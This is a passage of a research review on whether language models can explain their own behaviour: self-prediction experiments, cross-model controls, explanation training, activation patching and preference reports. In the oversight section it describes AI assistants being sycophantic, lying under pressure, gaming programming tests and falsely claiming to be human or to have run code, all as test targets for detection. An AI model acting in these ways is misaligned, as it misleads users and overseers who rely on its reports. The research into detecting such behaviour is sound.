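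The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six other datasets. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's answers about 17 points less accurately than Llama did. On average, the two models predicted their own answers about 15 points more accurately than each other's. In the hint results of Li and colleagues, the average difference was between 16 and 17 points.

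More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Llama also became better at predicting how often it would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, so they contained no direct information about these probabilities.

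The advantage was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model. When the models had to predict a feature of their own longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than a rule that always gives the most common reply. Binder and colleagues think self-simulation would explain this. A model might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones, but it can't compose a whole review before it produces its first word.

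Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction when they trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models had learned something about when Llama changes its answer. Self-simulation might be harder on this task because the model would have to work out its answers with and without the hint or follow-up and compare them before replying, but they did not test this.

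Later work has not consistently reproduced the positive result. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Zeng, Assis and Wang trained models to answer several kinds of question about their own and each other's behaviour. Models were not consistently better at questions about themselves, and Qwen could outperform Llama on questions about Llama. One pair, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-explanation on one task. The researchers conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

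### Comparisons without training

Some studies compare a model with other models that have had no training on the target. Song and colleagues did this with sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices. They set the temperature of four OpenAI and Google models to values from 0 to 2, then asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft) and say whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature was.

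In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences that they or the other models had written came from the low or high end of the temperature range. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

The experiment shows that a model can wrongly infer its own temperature setting from the style of its text. But it is a weak test of privileged access, because the software that picks each word applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so no activation contains the setting. The model could only infer it from the words already written, perhaps by noticing that they were unlikely by its own estimates. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether it can report facts that its activations do contain.

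The evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points the other way. The researchers scored explanations by how much they help a reader. A target model might read a description of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicts what the target will say about another patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two details. If $A_0$ is the second model's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is the share of errors that the explanation removes:

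$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 87% has a gain of 35%. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the average gains, in per cent:

| Target's family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
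| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it didn't depend on which model wrote them. Part of the difference may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and that the other models couldn't see. That can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma models don't reason before they answer and their own explanations were also better.

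The researchers conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it compared them with explanations from models that had never been trained on the target model's decisions. For example, the target may predict heart disease mainly from age and another model mainly from chest pain, and each will tend to mention the factor it relies on. If the other model had been trained on thousands of the target's decisions, it might have learned to mention age as well.

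A model's own explanation can also mislead. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model, an explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

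### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Hints are convenient because the experimenter knows the possible cause in advance, but most behaviour that people want explained has no planted cause. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated procedure, CHIVE, that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to search for the cause.

An investigator asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30.

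Changing the names to "upper" and "lower" reduced the mistake rate to 57%, while adding a comment explaining what the two numbers do reduced it only to 73%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. Gemma had relied on what the names "max" and "min" usually mean instead of following the arithmetic.

To find such cases, CHIVE collects 30 responses from the target to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt and writes a yes/no question to detect it. An Opus agent then proposes causes and tests them with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target responds another 30 times, and a separate model answers the same yes/no question about each response. A judge then rates how well the experiments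 support the proposed cause, and the researchers discard investigations with low ratings. To make training data more cheaply, they use fewer edits and ten responses per edit.

Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers on the measured effects of the edits rather than on Opus's write-up of each investigation, which may miss causes or be partly wrong. Each test question describes a behaviour and an edit, and asks whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and the researchers leave out anything in between. The "no" cases aren't obvious, because the investigator thought each of these causes plausible enough to test.

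The researchers use the same investigations for two kinds of training. In counterfactual prediction, the model reads its own earlier response and answers one of these yes/no questions. In open-ended explanation, the researchers ask the model why it behaved as it did and train it to reproduce the investigator's report, including the supporting experiments. They train Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus. They also train the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its investigations of itself, so that a stronger investigator's knowledge can't explain any improvement.

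Much of the scoring uses AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The explainer gives each claim a probability of being true. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability $s^+$ than the probability $s^-$ of a randomly chosen false claim, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose an explainer gives two true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.6 and 0.1. The true claim has the higher probability in three of the four pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so a model that answers "no" to everything can still have a high AUROC if it is less sure of "no" when the claim is true.

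After counterfactual prediction training, both models improved substantially on new investigations and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without any training on the target. The same was true for conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models into risky scenarios, although none of the training data came from it.

The training also carried over to hints, which it had never included. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in nearly every case that removing the hint would change its answer, whether or not it would. After training, it detected 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dispute, with false alarms in only 9% of the other cases. On exam questions it detected 83% of the changes, but with false alarms in 53% of the other cases. Even after training, the larger model rarely reported that a hint had mattered,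 and it detected 11% of the changes in moral verdicts and 45% of those in exam answers.

Open-ended explanation gave weaker results. The researchers asked the larger model why it had chosen an answer and checked whether it attributed the answer to the hint only when the hint had mattered. Training raised its accuracy from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. On the moral disputes, it learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion about equally often whether the opinion had changed the verdict (84%) or not (82%). On new investigations, the explanations produced after training helped weaker models predict the target's behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had better results because it used structured descriptions and simple decisions.

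### No self-advantage in either direction

Karvonen and colleagues ran the cross-trained control on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pair Li and colleagues had used for hints. They trained both models on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and separately trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. They then tested both models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

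All four trained explainers approached or matched Opus 4.8, which had not trained on either target. Training therefore brought the explainers to about the level of a strong outside reader. Their similar performance could mean that the transcripts contain nearly everything anyone can know about these claims without running the experiment. It could also mean that the targets have further information that this training did not teach them to use.

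Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading activations helps with these questions. They gave Opus 4.8 the results of three tools: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoder features. With Gemma-3-27B as the target, none of the tools improved Opus's AUROC, which was 0.814 from the transcript alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the three tools. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but those from the natural-language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

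In one case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Opus explained this correctly without the autoencoder. When it was given the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is a famous streamer.

If a model's activations don't record why it responded as it did, privileged access to those activations would not help it answer these questions. The researchers leave open whether the activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it.

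Changes to Qwen during training probably don't explain the tie. Training could have removed Qwen's advantage by turning it into a slightly different model from the one it was explaining. But when Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty to the training that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions did not improve.

### An observer that shares the target's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger self-advantage than any other study. A chat model normally writes as an assistant answering a user. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to also write as an observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer and the assistant use the same weights, and the observer can draw on the activations the model computes for the conversation.

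Half of the roughly 50,000 training examples ask what the assistant will do next. The other half ask about a response that a hidden instruction had shaped, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to work from the response without seeing the instruction. The researchers wanted to know whether this training would help people to catch misbehaviour, so they tested the observer on five tasks that it had not trained on:

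- **Sycophancy:** would the assistant have reached a different moral verdict if the user had not given an opinion?
- **Lies under pressure:** did the assistant give an answer it didn't believe because the user mentioned a harmful purpose?
- **Reward hacking:** is the assistant trying to game the tests in a programming task?
- **WeirdChat:** did the assistant lie, for instance by claiming to be human or to have run code that it never ran?
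- **Value leakage:** would the assistant's numerical estimate shift if, say, a donation to a good or bad cause depended on it?

For the control, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples about Qwen. They tried three learning rates for each, which determine how far each training step changes the parameters. The table gives the AUROC of the observer and of each control at its best learning rate:

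| Task | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Lies under pressure | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Reward hacking | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| WeirdChat | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Value leakage | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mean | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

The main text gives Inkling-Small's mean as 0.684, higher than any of the three results in the appendix. The difference is too small to affect the comparison. The researchers take the observer's lead as evidence that privileged access improves oversight.

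### Was the control strong enough?

GLM-5.3, a much larger model that had no training on Qwen, had a mean AUROC of 0.828 just from reading the transcripts, at least 0.14 higher than either cross-trained model. Training on thousands of facts about the target should help an outside reader, or at worst make little difference, so the low scores suggest that something other than a lack of access limited the cross-trained models' performance.

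The WeirdChat results show this most clearly. In one example, the assistant tells a fellow gamer that it is "a real, flesh-and-blood player" who lives in Singapore. Anyone who knows that the assistant is an AI can recognise the lie without seeing its activations. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on WeirdChat and the observer scored 0.984, but neither control got above 0.63 at any learning rate. Privileged access can't explain why the controls, both large models, scored so low on a task that is almost trivial for an outside reader.

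The answer format may be part of the problem. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", rather than letting the models write freely. For half of the value leakage task, Inkling-Small always placed less than 95% of its probability on the permitted answers. The researchers also don't report scores for the two controls before training, so it's unclear whether training helped them or made them worse. And since they did not train Qwen to explain Inkling-Small or Nemotron, we can't add and subtract scores in both directions to separate the observer's advantage in explaining itself from its general ability.

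Comparing the observer with GLM-5.3 avoids the weak controls, but GLM-5.3 was not trained on the target, so the observer's mean lead of about 0.08 could come from access, training or both. The observer had no lead on WeirdChat. Its largest gains over the other methods were on sycophancy and value leakage, where the question is what the assistant would have done if the prompt had been different.

Another result from the study helps to separate the effect of access from the effect of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on general examples of honesty that contained no facts about its own behaviour. With an added instruction to be honest, this version scored 0.868 on sycophancy, slightly higher than the observer's 0.863. So Qwen could do this task well without being trained on facts about itself, perhaps because it could work out its own verdict on the dispute. On value leakage, the honesty-trained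 version scored only 0.767, against 0.890 for the observer, so training on facts about the assistant may have mattered more there.

In a separate test, the models predicted features of a response that the assistant had not yet written, such as whether it would begin a joke with a greeting or go straight to the set-up. Each question had several possible answers:

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---:|
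| Activation oracle | 71 |
| Observer | 63 |
| Assistant, asked directly without this training | 58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48 |
| Cross-trained model | 43 |

The cross-trained model again did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on such questions. The untrained assistant's ten-point lead over GLM-5.3 is more informative, because neither model had this training and GLM-5.3 is much larger. As in Binder and colleagues' experiments, a model has an advantage in predicting what it is about to say. The activation oracle, also a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, did best, but its training had included predicting the assistant's responses from activations.

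The study therefore gives some evidence of a self-advantage, but the gap between 0.907 and the two cross-trained scores makes that evidence look much stronger than it is. Training GLM-5.3 on the observer's examples would be a fairer test. The researchers say that the observer may only have learned to model the assistant's behaviour, and that their results don't show whether it can describe internal states that never affect the output.

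### Why do the results conflict?

Li and colleagues found a self-advantage on hints, and Karvonen and colleagues found none on a wider range of edits with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why, but suggest two explanations. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues did not find it on hints either. Or varied questions may need more training, because both models must learn the target's general habits before the target can learn to use information that the other model lacks. Hints would require less of this initial learning, so an advantage could appear sooner. Karvonen and colleagues used nearly twice as many training examples as Li and colleagues, but spread them over far more kinds of behaviour. Repeating the comparison with larger training sets would show whether an advantage eventually appears.

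The form of the answer could also matter. Karvonen and colleagues asked only whether behaviour would change, while Li and colleagues also asked for the new answer, which is easier for a copy that shares the target's knowledge and mistakes. Li and colleagues scored the yes/no part separately, so their results can help check whether this difference matters. In the earlier version of their hint results, Llama and Qwen scored nearly the same on this part when explaining Llama (58.2 and 59.4), but Qwen did much better than Llama when explaining Qwen (73.4 and 52.4). Qwen was also well ahead at explaining itself in the revised results (87.0 and 70.5).

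Asking only for yes or no therefore appears to reduce the advantage without removing it. In the earlier version, the sum of the two self-explanation scores exceeds the sum of the other two by 19.8 on the yes/no part and by 33.2 on exact match. This comparison is rough because yes/no and exact-match scores are on different scales. But Qwen's 16.5-point lead in the revised results is too large for the answer format to explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for Qwen.

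A more promising explanation is that the explainers had different information in the two studies. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the explainer sees the question and the hint but not the target's answer. The copy can work out that answer for itself, while the other model has to guess it. In CHIVE, both explainers read the target's response, and the question includes how often the behaviour occurred. The other model therefore starts with information that only the copy could easily work out in the hint task.

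The length of the behaviour may matter for a similar reason. Li and colleagues asked about a single letter, and Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short answers but not for reviews and stories. CHIVE's questions are about responses of up to 500 tokens, and often about how frequently something happens across many responses. Self-simulation could help a model choose between B and C, but it would help little in predicting how a long explanation of code would change.

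CHIVE's quality filters could also have hidden an advantage for the model explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues removed between a third and two thirds of the claims because the behaviour lacked a clear, concrete cause. Trained Qwen3-8B and Opus were level on the filtered set, but on the vaguer claims Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.822 for Opus. This lead might come from self-access, or just from training on 37,000 claims about Qwen. Comparing Qwen with a Llama trained on the same claims could settle the question, but the researchers did this only on the filtered set.

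These differences suggest that a model has an advantage in explaining itself when it must work out a short answer that it can't read in the transcript. That would fit Binder and colleagues' main result, Li and colleagues' hint results, and the observer's gains on sycophancy and value leakage. It would also fit the tie in CHIVE and the lack of any lead over GLM-5.3 on WeirdChat. It fits less well with Binder and colleagues' result on hints, where GPT-4o predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

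No study has varied these conditions one at a time. A simple first step would be to repeat Li and colleagues' hint experiment and show both explainers the target's original answer. If Qwen's lead shrank, much of that lead would have come from access to its own original answer rather than to the hint's effect.

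## Do trained explanations follow the model's own current behaviour?

The comparisons between models used a fixed target, but users talk to the trained model, whose behaviour may no longer match the labels. For example, if training makes Qwen less likely to follow hints, a model that learned its labels perfectly would describe how it behaved before training.

Guo and colleagues found that this change can be large. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how hints affected its answers to MMLU questions. Within the first thousand training steps, its answers had moved far from the original model's, and almost all of the change was on prompts that contained the hint. Eventually, the trained and original models matched on both answers, with and without the hint, for only about 54% of questions.

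### Keeping behaviour close to the original

To limit the drift, Guo and colleagues added a second term to the loss. If $q$ is a question about a hint's effect, $e$ the correct explanation for the original model, and $x$ an ordinary prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

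The first term is the usual cross-entropy on explanations. The second, the behavioural regulariser, measures how far the current model's answer probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the original model's, $p_0$. It is zero when the two are identical. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the current model gives each 0.5, the regulariser is about 0.37. The regulariser's weight, $\lambda$, is 1 in the main experiments.

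With the regulariser, agreement during training settled at about 86%. The remaining drift is useful for an experiment because on some questions the correct explanation now differs between the original and the trained model.

### When the label describes the earlier model

In Guo and colleagues' simplest case, removing the hint changes the original model's answer from A to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation is now that the answer stays B.

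Both explanations give B as the answer without the hint and differ only on whether the hint changes it. A model that had learned on which questions hints changed the original Qwen's answer would output that the answer changes. The trained model outputs that it stays the same, which counts as wrong for the original model's behaviour but correct for the trained model's own.

The researchers scored every explanation both ways, on questions that were not in the training data. They call it introspective coupling when a model's explanations match its current behaviour better than the behaviour its labels came from. They trained a separate model for each of three tasks:

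| Task | What they removed from the prompt | Disagreements resolved in favour of current behaviour |
|---|---|---:|
| Exam questions from MMLU | A hint such as "Hint: A" | 79% |
| Moral disputes from a Reddit forum | An instruction framing the story as a Reddit post | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A statement of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

The percentages cover only the cases where the two correct explanations differ. Refusals were the hardest task because the model writes a free response, which a judge then classifies as refusing or complying. Refusals also rarely depended on the user's role, and removing the role turned compliance into refusal so seldom that the model never learned to predict this change.

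This is better evidence than a high benchmark score, because a model can do well on an ordinary test by learning the patterns in its labels, and here those patterns lead to the wrong answer. The comparison also involves only one model, so a difference in ability between Llama and Qwen can't explain the result. Without the regulariser, the ranking reversed, and the model's explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. Coupling also appeared with hints in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

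The overall scores show how many questions this evidence rests on. Let $d$ be the share of test questions on which the two correct explanations differ, $c$ the share of those on which the model describes its current behaviour, and $o$ the share on which it describes the original's. The two scores then differ by

$$\text{Self} - \text{Orig} = d\,(c - o)$$

In the hint task, the model's explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. On questions where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the current model 79% of the time and the original model at most 21% of the time. Given these figures, the two models must have differed on about 12% to 16% of the 1,400 test questions, or roughly 170 to 230 questions. That sample is large enough to distinguish 79% from an even split.

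### Could something simpler explain the result?

Each kind of behaviour remained about as common after training as before, and the model was accurate on both changed and unchanged answers, with F1 scores above 88 for each. If training had instead stopped the model from following hints altogether, "unchanged" would nearly always have been right and would have required no self-knowledge.

The new behaviour might also have been easier for any model to learn. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the first trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the first model explained itself. This is a demanding control because the copy started with the same knowledge and activation format, and learned from labels that described the first model. The copy's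 explanations again matched its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had trained on.

Explanation training causes the model's answers to drift, and it might also shift the model's behaviour towards its explanations. If the training inclines the model to say "unchanged" about some question, it might also make the model ignore the hint on that question. The explanation and behaviour would then match even though the model had not based one on the other.

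This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in another experiment Guo and colleagues changed the model's answers without training it on any explanations of them. They wrote nonsense questions in the MMLU format, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained Qwen on answers to these questions while also training it to explain the effect of hints on real ones. It then explained the effect of hints on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy.

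On new nonsense questions, for which the model had seen neither answers nor explanations, its explanations were 79.8% accurate. It followed the hint on these questions, so removing the hint changed its answer about three quarters of the time. Naming the letter it would choose without the hint was the hard part, because those choices were spread almost evenly over the four options. A Qwen model given the same explanation training, but without the nonsense questions, could explain the new model's behaviour only at chance.

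The results were similar when the researchers made the training more realistic by mixing explanation training with ordinary chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies, general web text or blunt refusals. In all four cases, the model's explanations shifted along with its behaviour. A developer might therefore be able to ask a model about side effects of its training without collecting new labels, at least for the kind of question on which it had learned to explain itself.

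### Patching the answer and the explanation together

If the model bases its explanation on its answer, changing the computation that produces the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They paired prompts that contained the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one prompt but not the other. They copied an activation from one prompt (the donor) into the matching layer and token of the other (the recipient), both when the model was answering and when it was explaining.

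To put the effects on one scale, they used the logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If $\ell$ is the difference between the logits of two competing outputs, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{recipient}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's result. If the difference is 4 for the donor, −2 for the recipient and 1 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

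Across layers and tokens, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 for the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 for Qwen before any explanation training. The comparison matters because any model that uses the same hint to answer and to explain would show some correlation. The unregularised model had also learned to explain the original Qwen fairly accurately, but its explanations relied much less on the activations behind its own answers.

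These figures concern the answer with the hint. To know whether a hint matters, a model must also know what it would answer without the hint, and the evidence about that answer is weaker. When Guo and colleagues patched prompts that had no hint, the largest effects were about half as big. Effects on the answer and the explanation were correlated only when the donor was a prompt whose answer depended on the hint, and not in the reverse direction. They can't explain the asymmetry, but note that the measurement is noisier because the patched tokens are no longer the same in both prompts.

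The patching results fit self-simulation well. If the model compares its own answers with and without the hint, its explanations will change whenever its answers do, even without updated labels. Self-simulation would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who require a second-order representation. Guo and colleagues claim only "behavioral introspection", meaning that a model's explanations match its outputs. They explicitly do not claim metacognitive awareness or complete access to internal computations.

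### When does coupling appear?

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Several results support this. For example, when the team varied the regulariser's weight $\lambda$, coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, where the drift in behaviour also fell sharply.

In a more direct test, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share described the model's current behaviour and the rest were deliberately wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. In all these runs, the model's answers matched the original Qwen's only about half the time, so how closely its behaviour matched the labels mattered more than how closely it matched the original model.

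The 70% threshold does not always hold. Another experiment replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama, while still regularising behaviour towards Qwen. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of questions, yet the trained Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The learning rate probably explains some of the discrepancy, since it was five times higher in the test that produced the threshold, and wrong labels did little damage at the lower rate.

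Two findings don't fit the hypothesis. With LoRA, coupling appeared only at rank 96 or above (the rank determines how many parameters LoRA adds), although behaviour drifted at every rank. The second finding, about the learning rate, is a more serious problem. As the researchers raised the rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, the model moved further from the one its labels described, and the gap between the two scores grew. The hypothesis predicts that coupling should weaken and disappear as the model moves away.

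Part of that growth is arithmetic, because more drift means a larger $d$, which widens the gap even if the model resolves disagreements in the same proportion as before. The result still counts against the hypothesis, which predicted that the gap would close. Guo and colleagues present it as counter-evidence and suggest that large training steps may push the model to reuse the mechanisms that produce its answers. They had written in their ICML conference abstract that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay similar to behaviour, but in the full paper they call this similarity "an important factor".

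A regulariser is not always enough to improve self-explanation, since Karvonen and colleagues used a similar penalty and Qwen's predictions did not become more accurate. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one type of question, with one kind of removable cue.

### Reporting the reasons for a choice

A model can predict a hint's effect by working out its answer with and without the hint, but this method does not reveal the reasons for a choice. For example, simulating a choice between two condos shows which one the model would pick, but not how much the ceiling height counted. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report such reasons.

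They invented decision rules for 100 characters, each with one type of purchase or choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option has five attributes, and each character has a weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each of them. The character picks the option $o$ with the higher total

$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, put on a common scale. The weights are random, so Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

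Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights given to each attribute. They then estimated the weights each model used from its new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. They also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not look back at their choices.

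In a second round of training, the models saw correct reports for half of the characters, and the researchers tested them on the other half. They also asked about 100 new characters, for whom the models had never learned any weights and had to rely on their existing ideas about what such a character would like. These are the correlations between the reported weights and those the models used:

| What the models reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
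|---|---:|---:|
| Trained weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters' weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters' weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the accuracy of the reports about trained weights, because the original models had the same common sense and did badly. The correlations after training are close to the highest measured for people describing their own choices, which is about 0.80.

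The results for new characters are harder to interpret. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of the Qwen models they tested reported preferences with better than chance accuracy before any fine-tuning. They suggest that common sense guides both the choices and the reports. If most people prefer quiet hotels, a model may choose quiet hotels and report that preference without the report drawing on how it made the choice. Training on reports clearly improved accuracy, but a different model with the same training might have described these preferences just as well.

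An outsider can also recover the weights by observing enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them. Singh and colleagues therefore point out that the access is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

### Stored self-knowledge and causal bypass

A model could correctly report its trained weights in two ways. It might observe how it makes the decision and report what it finds. Or fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might also have stored a fact, "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the models to report the weights without any "looking inward". Singh and colleagues add that the weights are stable traits, and that a model can report them without monitoring any particular decision.

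In Morris and Plunkett's *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), two members of the same team gave the problem a name. When an experimenter changes an internal state to see whether a report depends on it, the intended chain is

$$\text{intervention} \rightarrow \text{internal state} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

However, fine-tuning could change a model's decisions and, independently, what it says about them. The report would then be correct and would change with every new round of fine-tuning, without depending on the process it describes. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing and raise it as an objection to their own study.

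They compare it with someone who has read that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly say "I'm probably doing that now" without having noticed it happening. A model that relies on stored knowledge in this way may be wrong about itself in situations its training did not cover, whereas a report that depends on the actual process should stay accurate.

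A stored description explains the preference reports better than it explains the results on hints. A model can't use a description like "I tend to follow hints" to predict which letter it would choose on a nonsense question it has never seen, so it has to work that out when asked. For Macbeth's condos, though, one stored set of preference weights would be enough to answer every question the researchers asked.

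To rule out bypassing, Morris and Plunkett recommend an intervention that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state itself. Even then, the prompt's wording may affect the report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered activations related to emotion-like states in three open models and asked the models what the effect would be. Example answers from the wrong intervention shifted the models' reports towards those examples, but less so when the prompt explicitly tied the question to the right intervention. Konrad recommends keeping the intervention fixed and changing the examples to see whether the report stays the same.

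### Internal signs of a faithful report

If a model stores one set of weights for choosing and a separate description for reporting, the two tasks should depend on different parts of the network. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with the same kind of characters and choices. They trained Qwen3-32B with LoRA on choices but not reports. Early in training, the model chose well but reported badly. By step 3,000, its reports had a correlation of 0.83 with its choices.

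To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the LoRA parameters layer by layer. In the later version, the preferences depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than in the early version. They suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in layers early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use.

When researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model made good choices but couldn't report on them accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers did not, and some of those models gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. Because the researchers controlled which layers could change, this is good evidence that the location of the trained layers affects how accurate the reports are.

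Next, they tried to tell which models reported faithfully without reading the reports. They froze the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and added a small set of new parameters to each to teach it one new character's preferences. They made 32 matched pairs of models this way. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each group of new parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

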